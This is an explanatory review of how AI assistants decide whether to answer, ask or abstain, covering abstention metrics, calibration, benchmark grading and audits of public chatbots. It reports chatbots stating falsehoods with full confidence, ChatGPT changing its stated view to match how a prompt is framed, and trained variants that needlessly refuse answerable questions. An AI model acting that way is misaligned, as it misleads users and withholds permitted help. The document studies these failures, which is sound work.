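*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a legal assistant, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The assistant retrieves the right clause and replies that yes, employees qualify after two years of continuous service. But this user has worked for the employer for only fourteen months. The reply is faithful to the clause, but the assistant never asks how long the user has worked there, which determines whether they qualify.

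The same question can raise other kinds of doubt, each of which needs a different reply.

| Source of doubt | Example | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Several readings, or a missing detail | The user hasn't given their length of service | A question about length of service |
| Missing evidence | The documents cover holiday pay but not redundancy | A statement that the redundancy rules are missing |
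| Conflicting evidence | One page gives a qualifying period of one year, another gives two | Both periods, each with its source |
| False premise | The user asks how much is due, "since everyone qualifies after a year" | A correction: the period is two years |

The assistant can't choose between these replies using a single confidence score. If the model answers the redundancy question ten times, five times with "yes" and five with "no", the disagreement could come from the missing detail or from conflicting pages. The assistant therefore also needs to check the question for missing details and the documents for gaps and contradictions.

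### When is an answer worth giving?

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs c and an abstention earns 0. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected value is

p − c(1 − p).

This is greater than 0, the value of abstaining, when p(1 + c) > c. The assistant should therefore answer when

p > c/(1 + c).

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
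|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |

When errors carry no penalty, even a wild guess is worth making. When the penalty for an error is three times the credit for a right answer, the assistant should be more than 75 per cent sure before it answers. If it can also ask the user a question, as in the earlier ask-or-guess calculation, it should usually be even more certain before guessing, because a clarifying question, unlike an abstention, may lead to a right answer.

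The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose an assistant estimates p at 0.9 but is right only 60 per cent of the time. With c = 3, it will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. A developer can check calibration by grouping answers to labelled questions by confidence and measuring each group's accuracy.

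### Scoring a system that can abstain

Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that were justified, and abstention recall is the share of questions the system should decline that it actually declines.

Take an invented test with 70 answerable and 30 unanswerable questions. System A answers everything, while System B sometimes abstains.

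| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong answers to answerable questions | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong answers to unanswerable questions | 30 | 6 |
| Abstentions on answerable questions | 0 | 8 |
| Abstentions on unanswerable questions | 0 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Coverage | 100% | 68% |
| Risk | 40% | 19% |
| Score with −1 per error | 20 | 42 |

A has higher accuracy, but B scores 22 points higher when each wrong answer subtracts a point. B overtakes A once c, the penalty for a wrong answer, exceeds about 0.19, so B is the better choice for a user who minds a wrong answer at least a fifth as much as they value a right one.

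B's abstention precision is 24/32, or 75 per cent, and its recall is 24/30, or 80 per cent. It refused 8 of the 70 answerable questions, an excessive-refusal rate of 11 per cent. Its seven wrong answers to answerable questions don't affect its abstention recall, because here the system should abstain only on unanswerable questions. Some tests instead include every question the model would get wrong, so recall figures from different tests may not be comparable.

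B's advantage also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. On the 70 answerable questions alone, with −1 per error, A scores 50 and B scores 48. If both systems' rates on each kind of question stay the same, B scores higher once more than about 3.4 per cent of questions are unanswerable. A tester should therefore report results for the two kinds separately, so a developer can reweight them to match real use.

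Precision and recall are often combined into an F1 score, which can reward a system for refusing nearly everything. If 30 of 100 questions should not be answered, a system that abstained on all 100 would have a recall of 100 per cent, a precision of 30 per cent and an F1 of 46 per cent, despite answering none of the other 70.

If a system gives each answer a confidence score, the tester can also vary the threshold for answering and plot risk against coverage to get a risk-coverage curve. Suppose B's 40 most confident answers include 2 errors, and B would get 58 right if it had to answer every question.

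| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Risk | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38 | 2 | 5% | 36 | 32 |
| 68% | 55 | 13 | 19% | 42 | 16 |
| 100% | 58 | 42 | 42% | 16 | −68 |

Raising coverage from 40 to 68 per cent adds 17 right answers and 11 wrong ones, so the added answers are 61 per cent accurate. This is above the 50 per cent threshold for c = 1 but below the 75 per cent threshold for c = 3, so the best coverage differs between the last two columns. To compare two systems fairly, a tester should use their curves to compare risk at the same coverage, because a system that answers only easy questions will usually have a low risk.

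### Token probability and stated confidence

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer) = Π P(w_i | question, documents, w_1 … w_(i−1)),

where w_i is the i-th token. The calculation costs almost nothing, but it measures how likely the wording is, which is different from how likely the claim is to be true. "Tbilisi" and "The capital is Tbilisi" make the same claim and share its probability between them. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities. Retrieval adds another problem, because a false passage in the prompt makes its own words more likely, so a model that copies the error can do so with high probability.

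Further training can also make these probabilities less reliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model with rewards, and less closely afterwards. GPT-4 is an old model, so the charts don't show how much such training affects calibration in current models.

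An assistant can instead ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model, including those that don't expose token probabilities, but the stated confidence is generated text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that training on their preferences passes this bias on to models. It also says that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. A developer therefore needs to compare stated confidence with actual accuracy before using it to decide when the assistant should answer.

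### Agreement between repeated answers

When a model doesn't know an answer, it may guess differently each time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July (or 7 March, if the month came first), 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Semantic entropy turns this variation into a number. The system samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates

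H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If seven name Merry Clayton and three name Lisa Fischer, H is 0.61, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. Grouping by meaning avoids the problem of different wordings sharing the probability, but a model usually does the grouping and can make mistakes.

Repeated answers carry useful information. In the belief-augmented generation experiments, Baan and colleagues compared models given ten of their own sampled answers with models given only instructions on when to answer, ask or abstain. They then measured how accurate each model's ordinary answers were on the questions it answered and on those it declined.

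| Model | Method | Accuracy on questions answered | Accuracy on questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Instructions only | 45.2% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Ten sampled answers | 68.5% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Instructions only | 63.1% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ten sampled answers | 67.3% | 19.5% |

A wider gap means the model was better at picking out questions it would get wrong. The samples widened the gap from 26 to 56 points for Qwen3-14B and from 36 to 48 points for Gemini. These models answered without retrieval, and the figures cover only their first decision, before any reply from the user.

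Measuring entropy again after the user answers a clarifying question can help identify the source of doubt. On average, the user's reply lowered entropy by 54 per cent for Gemini but by only 1.7 per cent for OLMo3-7B. Baan and colleagues link the small drop to missing knowledge, since a model that lacks the fact will keep guessing even when the question is clear. If the answers still vary after clarification, abstaining is probably better than asking again.

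However, agreement between answers is weak evidence that they are correct when they share a source of error. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, although the answer is 1. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 90 per cent of the time and the right answer 10 per cent of the time. Two independent samples will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and 99 per cent of those agreements will be on the wrong answer.

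Retrieval can make such false agreement more common. If all ten samples use the same five passages and the only relevant one names Kutaisi as Georgia's capital, most or all of the answers may repeat that error. More samples would measure the model's response to those passages more precisely but would not test whether the passages are correct. A better check would repeat the search with different wording or in another collection, although it would miss the error if the new pages had copied the same mistake. Ambiguity can also go unnoticed, because a model that always reads an unclear question the same way will give consistent answers.

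### Signals from the documents

Some systems use the retriever's similarity score as a measure of confidence. Baidya defines retrieval confidence as the highest similarity between the query and any retrieved passage, and adds three other signals:

A = confidence × coverage × (1 − ambiguity) × (1 − conflict).

Here, unlike earlier, coverage means the share of the query's terms that appear in the retrieved text. Ambiguity is an average of simple warning signs, such as a very short query or a pronoun with no clear referent. Conflict is the average dissimilarity between the passages' embeddings.

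Each signal can mislead. The redundancy clause would have high confidence and coverage, even though the user's length of service is missing. The conflict score has a more basic problem, because contradictory texts can have very similar embeddings. A passage naming Tbilisi as Georgia's capital and one naming Kutaisi differ by a single word, while two accurate passages about different parts of a question may have dissimilar embeddings. A is also not a probability. If all four factors are 0.8, A is 0.41, so a developer needs to check how often answers with that score are right before comparing it with c/(1 + c).

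More elaborate retrieval may not solve the problem. Baidya compared a basic retrieval pipeline with one that had better chunking, hybrid search, reranking and a step in which the model reviewed its own answer. The rate of hallucination (plausible but false or unsupported content) rose from 42.7 per cent with the basic pipeline to 51.7 per cent with the enhanced one. Baidya argues that better retrieval finds more plausible-looking evidence, which encourages the model to answer. That may be right, but the enhanced pipeline changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which change caused the increase.

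A model can separately judge whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question. This checks for missing evidence more directly than a similarity score does, and it can identify what is missing. But sufficient text can be false, models often answer correctly without sufficient text, and the model's judgment can be wrong. The result is therefore best used as one input to the estimate of p, unless the assistant must answer only from its documents.

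### Reading the model's internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these activations, such as whether the model's answer will be right. *Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses probes in a method called SABER.

To create training data, they had each model answer about 69,000 question-document pairs twice, once from parametric knowledge alone and once with the document. They labelled each answer right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. When both answers are wrong, the model should abstain.

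For a new question, SABER works as follows:

1. It records the model's activations on the question alone.
2. The model writes three lines of reasoning from memory and three based only on the document.
3. The model reads each line of reasoning again with a prompt to evaluate it, and SABER averages the activations from this second reading for each source.
4. One probe estimates the probability that the answer from memory is right, and another does the same for the answer from the document.
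5. If neither estimate reaches 0.5, SABER abstains. Otherwise it returns the answer with the higher estimate.

The answering rule gives the threshold of 0.5 when c = 1. If the estimates are well calibrated, a developer who considers errors three times as serious can raise the threshold to 0.75 without retraining.

Zhu and colleagues compared SABER with methods given an added instruction that allowed them to answer "I don't know". The table gives results for two of the four models, in per cent. A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.

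| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: coverage | Llama 3.1 8B: risk | Llama 3.1 8B: score | Qwen2.5 7B: coverage | Qwen2.5 7B: risk | Qwen2.5 7B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 72.9 | 36.4 | 19.8 | 87.1 | 43.6 | 11.1 |
| Internal-Eval (prompted self-assessment) | 89.2 | 49.7 | 0.5 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 0.8 |
| Implicit-SCR (prompted self-assessment) | 59.8 | 28.8 | 25.4 | 81.6 | 38.5 | 18.8 |
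| SABER | 65.0 | 16.2 | 43.9 | 58.5 | 12.9 | 43.4 |

With Llama, SABER answered more questions than Implicit-SCR, the best prompted method, and made far fewer errors. With c = 3, these replies would score about 23 for SABER and −9 for Implicit-SCR. With Qwen, SABER answered many fewer questions, which partly explains the difference in risk. But when Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods at equal coverage, SABER's risk was 19 to 53 per cent lower across the four models.

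Their results also show how an F1 score can mislead. Qwen2.5 3B without documents answered only 6.3 per cent of questions, and more than half of those answers were wrong. Yet its abstention F1 of 62.3 per cent was the second highest for that model, after SABER's, because abstaining was correct for so many of the questions.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reliable refusal requires access to the model's internal states, but their comparison doesn't establish this. SABER's probes were trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the self-assessment prompts gave the models only instructions. A stronger test would calibrate a competing method, such as semantic entropy or stated confidence, on the same labels. All four models also have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may be better at prompted self-assessment.

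SABER requires access to activations, so only the provider could use it with a closed model. The probes are small, but six lines of reasoning and six further readings add considerable computation to each question. Probes also learn patterns that accompany right answers in their training data, and those patterns may not hold in another field. A developer should check the probes again on questions from the assistant's users. A plausible false document about something the model has never encountered is likely to remain hard to detect, because nothing the model has learned contradicts it.

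### How grading rewards guessing

A model that abstains when unsure can score lower than one that guesses. If a benchmark gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", the best strategy is always to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, grade this way. The exception, WildBench, has a model rate replies on a scale, but under its instructions an abstention may still score lower than a fairly good answer that contains a hallucination.

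"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from others. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper predicts that the pretrained model will invent at least about 20 per cent of birthdays. Country capitals appear many times, so models rarely get them wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain when it doesn't know a fact, but developers choose between models partly by their benchmark scores, which reward guessing.

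Search reduces the number of unknown facts but doesn't change the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing convincing, a system may still earn a point by guessing but not by abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, adds that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some questions have no answer, but that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

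*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors, but a ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead.

Their remedy is an "open rubric", in which the question states the penalty for a wrong answer. In the 2025 version, the model is told to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and the penalty for an error is t/(1 − t). This formula is the answering rule rearranged to give the penalty for a chosen threshold. One line of the 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3, as does the 2026 paper.

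A test can also reward abstention directly. With t = 0.75, it could give 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so the incentives are the same as with a penalty of 3 for an error. Rousseau and colleagues' Reliability-Aware Score also rewards abstention, but varies the reward with the quality of the evidence.

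Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero. They would have done better by never answering. If an error costs L, the average score is

coverage × [(1 − risk) − L × risk],

which is negative when risk exceeds 1/(1 + L). At a penalty of 3, then, more than a quarter of each model's answers were wrong, although the instructions made it worthwhile to answer only when at least 75 per cent sure. At a penalty of 9, more than a tenth were wrong. SimpleQA supplies no documents, so these results don't show how well the same models judge answers based on retrieved text.

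The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce errors. The model answered twice and abstained if it judged its answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this lowered both errors and accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, it improved the score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that improvement came from the second attempt.

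The experiment supports the claim that grading affects which systems look best. It doesn't test whether models developed under open rubrics would hallucinate less. The right penalty depends on the use, since an error about an elevator's weight limit matters more than one about an acronym. Stating the penalty gives every model the same known rule, though it doesn't determine what the penalty should be.

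### Do reasoning models abstain less?

Models trained to reason at length usually learn from problems with a correct answer, so they may learn to answer even when there isn't one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested models on many kinds of unanswerable questions. According to its subtitle, reasoning models fail on such questions, and Liang and colleagues summarize its results more broadly, writing that mainstream models often fail to abstain when they should.

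Liang and colleagues compare DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, a general model from the same company. Their test, Abstain-Test, draws mostly on tasks from *AbstentionBench*.

| Test | V3: abstained on unanswerable questions | R1: abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 58.4% | 52.2% |
| Abstain-QA | 31.2% | 9.1% |
| SelfAware | 72.1% | 63.8% |

R1 abstained less than V3 on all three tests, though it was more accurate on the answerable questions in the two tests that measured this. On Abstain-QA, its accuracy was 83.4 per cent, against 77.5 per cent for V3. R1's lower abstention fits the concern about reasoning training, but a single pair of models can't show that the training caused it.

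Later results are more mixed. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, abstained more than o4-mini on SimpleQA. Higher reasoning effort barely changed how often o4-mini abstained in Xie and colleagues' test, but it reduced GPT-5-mini's wrong answers in Rousseau and colleagues' test, partly because the model kept searching until it reached the limit. Reasoning models can therefore learn to abstain, but these studies use different questions and rules, so they can't show how much newer models would improve on *AbstentionBench*. Measuring that would require running the benchmark on the models of 2026 and reporting excessive refusal separately.

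### Training for abstention, and the cost of excessive refusal

Liang and colleagues trained Abstain-R1, a version of Qwen2.5 3B, first on worked examples of good answers and abstentions, then with rewards on a mix of roughly 70 per cent answerable and 30 per cent unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were as follows.

| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
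| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the right explanation of what is missing | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

These rewards teach the model to distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but not to admit when it doesn't know an answer. On an answerable question, a wrong guess scores one point higher than "I don't know", so the training still encourages the model to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

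The table compares Abstain-R1 with other versions of the same small model on Abstain-Test, in per cent.

| Version | Right on answerable questions | "I don't know" on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Also identified what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Original model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
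| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Abstain-R1 with no penalty for needless abstention | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |

Abstain-R1 abstained far more often on unanswerable questions than the original model and was 8.4 points more accurate on answerable ones. Liang and colleagues conclude that abstaining more often didn't reduce accuracy on answerable questions. But training usually improves accuracy anyway, so the fairer comparison is with the version trained without unanswerable questions. Abstain-R1 was 10.3 points less accurate than that version and wrongly replied "I don't know" to a fifth of answerable questions.

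Whether this trade-off is worthwhile again depends on the penalty for errors and the mix of questions. With a one-point penalty per error, the two trained versions score almost the same on answerable questions, at 34.8 for Abstain-R1 and 35.5 for the other. Abstain-R1 is then the better choice once just over 1 per cent of questions are unanswerable. With a half-point penalty, that threshold rises to about 15 per cent. With no penalty, Abstain-R1 scores lower whatever the mix.

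Removing the penalty for needless abstention produced the highest abstention rate on unanswerable questions but raised excessive refusals from 20.4 to 36.2 per cent. This version would rank first on a test with only unanswerable questions, although it gives fewer right answers than the original model.

The improvement was also smaller on unfamiliar tests. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 58.7 points on Abstain-Test, which uses the same kinds of task as the worked examples in training, but by only 10.1 points on Abstain-QA and 9.1 on SelfAware. SelfAware left little room for improvement because the original model already abstained on 82.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions. None of these tests measures what happens when an assistant's search returns misleading documents.

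Baidya also found that training helps. The planner, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned to choose between answering, asking and abstaining, raised abstention recall from 13.3 to 58.1 per cent and lowered the hallucination rate from 42.7 to 33.8 per cent. But five examples in the prompt gave Qwen2.5 3B most of Abstain-R1's improvement on unanswerable questions, so Baidya's claim that changes made without training can't achieve this kind of judgement is too strong. A developer can therefore try a prompt first, and train the model only if the prompt leaves too many false answers or causes too many needless refusals.

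## What have tests of public assistants found?

Public assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer many factual questions correctly, but auditors keep finding outdated facts, answers that change from day to day and errors stated with full confidence. An audit tests the version of a product that people use, with the company's own search tool, settings and filters. Published error rates range from about 4 per cent to more than 60 per cent, largely because of differences in what the auditors asked and what they counted as an error.

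### The same questions every day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Staff compared the replies by hand with benchmark answers, judging whether each was accurate, up to date, open about its sources and limits, consistent over time and balanced on civic questions.

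Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claim behind the more sensitive questions. Mostly, the chatbots erred by giving old figures as current ones or by giving a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. The second error is typical when a question is underspecified, as it was here because the user hadn't said where they lived.

The five chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report that gives examples from the test. The test began in mid-July 2026.

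| Subject | Wrong reply | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly support for asylum seekers | £8.86 (Gemini and Claude, in some replies) | £9.95 since June 2025 |
| England's last major football trophy | 2022 (several chatbots, on some days) | 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship |
| UK prime minister | Keir Starmer (DeepSeek, 15 September) | Andy Burnham, since July |
| Small-boat arrivals, January to June 2026 | 12,210 (Gemini, 4 August) | A lower number, because this one included 1 August |

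Some chatbots gave the right year for the football trophy on some days but not others, so a user who asked once couldn't tell whether the answer was right. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the replies sounded equally confident whether they were right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet.

Repeating the questions daily reveals changes that a single round would miss, but it doesn't show what caused them. An answer may differ from one day to the next because the model generated different wording, the search returned other pages, or the company updated the product.

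### False claims and the decline of refusals

In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) published a separate analysis of false claims circulating online, about subjects such as AI-generated images, wars and royal disputes. Its staff questioned chatbots about the claims before and after publishing their own fact checks, and several models gave misinformation both times. Each fact check added a document that the chatbots could find, so comparing the answers before and after is a natural experiment on the effect of changing the document collection. The later errors show that publishing a correction online is not always enough, but they don't show whether the chatbots failed to find the correction or read it and still repeated the false claim.

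NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has run a similar test repeatedly since 2024. IDM's *NewsGuard Launches AI News Misinformation Monitor* describes the original method. Each of ten chatbots received 30 prompts in three styles: a neutral question about a false claim, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Graders counted failures to answer separately from errors, but they counted a reply that repeated the claim with a note of caution as misinformation, so the figures don't measure how often a chatbot expressed doubt.

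| Edition | Repeated the false claim | Gave no real answer |
|---|---|---|
| First edition, 2024 | 30% | 29% |
| August 2024 | About 18% | 31% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% |

The later figures come from The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*, and the 18 per cent is simply half of 35. NewsGuard links the change to live web search, which let chatbots answer questions they used to refuse but also exposed them to planted and unreliable pages. Fewer refusals would not account for the whole rise, because about a quarter of the August 2024 replies that took a position repeated the false claim, compared with 35 per cent a year later. The chatbots may have previously refused the hardest questions, or the later claims may have been more convincing. The tested claims change with the news, and even the two 2024 editions have error rates that differ by about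 12 points.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28 per cent for January 2026, from testing 11 chatbots on ten new claims. That is lower than in August 2025, but the choice of claims could easily account for a difference this large. None of these figures estimates how often an ordinary user receives a false answer, because every question concerns a known falsehood and, in the original method, a third of the prompts were written to elicit one.

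Other audits also found that chatbots seldom declined to answer. In 2026, the Open Data Institute ran more than 22,000 prompts about British public services on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as small open models. The models rarely admitted that they didn't know, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. However, Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, which tested three chatbots before the 2024 UK election, found that Gemini often refrained from answering, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered.

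The Tow Center for Digital Journalism had reported the same weakness in March 2025 in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered wrongly more than 60 per cent of the time, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*. ChatGPT Search, the only tool that answered all 200 queries, was completely right on 28 per cent and completely wrong on 57 per cent. Paid chatbots gave more confident wrong answers than free ones.

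The Tow Center chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. Some tools may still have had trouble finding the articles, because some of the publishers blocked AI companies' web crawlers.

### Same-day news, with search on and off

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to combining an audit with a controlled experiment. On each of 14 days in February 2026, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash write 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions with their own search tools switched on. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6 per cent, compared with 85.0 per cent for GPT-5 and 69.0 per cent for the older GPT-4o mini.

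Multiple-choice questions inflate chatbots' scores. Suzgun and colleagues asked one day's questions with and without answer options, and accuracy was 86.9 per cent with five options and about 71 per cent with none. When they switched search off for the US and Canadian questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. The chatbots still got 51 to 61 per cent right, so more than half of these "same-day" questions could be answered from older knowledge or with a good guess.

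Accuracy on Hindi questions was 79 per cent, compared with 89 to 91 per cent for the other languages. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service had put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7 per cent, but one chatbot answered 10 per cent after finding an English page that gave 10 to 12 per cent. The gap is probably real, since every chatbot did worst in Hindi, but its size is uncertain because all the queries came from servers in the United States and the Hindi questions covered more local news.

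Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested the same ten false claims in Mandarin and English, which avoided the problem of different subjects. Eleven tools repeated the claims in 33 per cent of replies in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English. But ten claims are so few that a single one, repeated by every tool in Mandarin and rejected by every tool in English, would produce a gap of ten points.

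Suzgun and colleagues also altered one detail in each of 100 questions about US and Canadian news and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". One question asked for a figure from the Heritage Foundation that came from another organization. The table's figure for Gemini 3 Pro comes from Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026).

| Chatbot | Flagged the false detail | Chose the right option |
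|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The same four chatbots scored between 88 and 96 per cent on ordinary questions, so their scores fell steeply. But the second column is a harsh measure because it counts only abstaining as correct. A chatbot that credited the figure to the correct organization and then selected that figure would be marked wrong, although a user who saw the correction would be well served. GPT-5's result is more worrying because it usually didn't detect the false detail.

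### An audit graded by the auditor's own model

Forum AI, a company founded in 2025, put 3,136 prompts about news and public affairs to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and published the results in May 2026. The company claims in *Introducing NewsBench* that a reply about the US midterm elections has a 90 per cent chance of being flawed, counting factual errors, political bias and poor choice of sources. Factual errors alone affected nearly 36 per cent of the election replies, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

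Across all subjects, about 30 per cent of replies contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9 per cent for ChatGPT, 25 for Gemini, 41 for Claude and 43 for Grok. Claude had the best average score for source quality despite its high error rate.

Forum AI graded the replies with its own AI model. Its *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes how the company develops criteria with specialists and calibrates its AI judges on their ratings and reasoning. The judges reached 86 per cent agreement with the experts' consensus, but that single figure isn't enough to correct the chatbots' reported error rates. A judge that wrongly flagged 14 per cent of accurate replies would have given ChatGPT an error rate of 14 per cent even if every reply had been accurate. ChatGPT's rate was 9 per cent, so the judges must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of its accurate replies,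 and their other mistakes must have been missed errors or mistakes on other chatbots' replies. Correcting the comparison would require the judges' error rates for each chatbot separately. Anthropic told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data.

Forum AI also tested two opposing statements, "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT changed its view to match the prompt. Grok took the right-wing position both times, while Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without endorsing either. A test with only one of the statements would have missed ChatGPT's switch, but one pair is too little evidence to characterize any of the four assistants.

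### Why the error rates don't fit on one scale

The table shows the percentage of replies that failed in three of these audits.

| Audit | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | xAI | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 40 | 17 | 10 | – | Repetition of a known false claim |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | 15 | 4 | 10 | 5 | Wrong option in a multiple-choice question |
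| Forum AI, May 2026 | 9 | 25 | 41 | 43 | Any factual error in the reply |

OpenAI's product has the highest rate in the first two rows and the lowest in the third. These results don't necessarily contradict one another, because the audits tested different abilities. A chatbot can be good at rejecting a famous hoax and still get a share price slightly wrong.

Marking a reply wrong if it contains any error also penalizes longer replies. If two chatbots each get 98 per cent of their claims right, but one makes five claims per reply and the other makes 20, about 10 per cent of the shorter replies will contain an error, compared with 33 per cent of the longer ones. Differences in length might explain part of Forum AI's ranking, and a count of errors per claim would help to show whether they do.

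Human graders may count faults other than factual errors. In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists assessed four assistants' replies to 100 questions about the news, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. They found significant problems in 51 per cent of the replies, but their seven criteria included impartiality, context and the handling of BBC content.

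The products also change over time. In September 2026, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all newer versions than those in the February news test. A company can also offer several AI products at once. *Can you trust AI?*, by the British consumer organization Which?, found that Google's search summaries and its Gemini chatbot performed differently on the same questions.

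Measuring progress therefore requires repeating the same test. The Next Web states that the Tow Center's numbers "have not improved" and cites Forum AI's study as evidence. But the Tow Center asked tools to identify articles, while Forum AI asked about current affairs, so Forum AI's study can't show whether the Tow Center's result still holds. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of voters' questions, reports that accuracy is improving, though ChatGPT and Google's AI still give incomplete and inconsistent answers.

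### Why an audit rarely identifies the cause

Laboratory tests usually fix the document collection, whereas a public assistant depends on what its company can find and is allowed to read. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its replies in the February test, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. Suzgun and colleagues think the BBC's restrictions on automated visitors explain this difference as much as the quality of the search tools does. An audit's results reflect such restrictions, as well as software updates, safety filters and the state of the web that day.

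The auditor normally sees only the reply and its citations. DeepSeek might have named Keir Starmer as prime minister because it didn't search, because it found an old page, or because it misread a current one. The small-boat figure is a rare exception, because Full Fact could work out from the number how Gemini had reached it. The chatbot had taken the total of 14,526 arrivals up to 1 August and subtracted July's 2,316. Both figures were correct, but Gemini didn't account for the extra day in the total.

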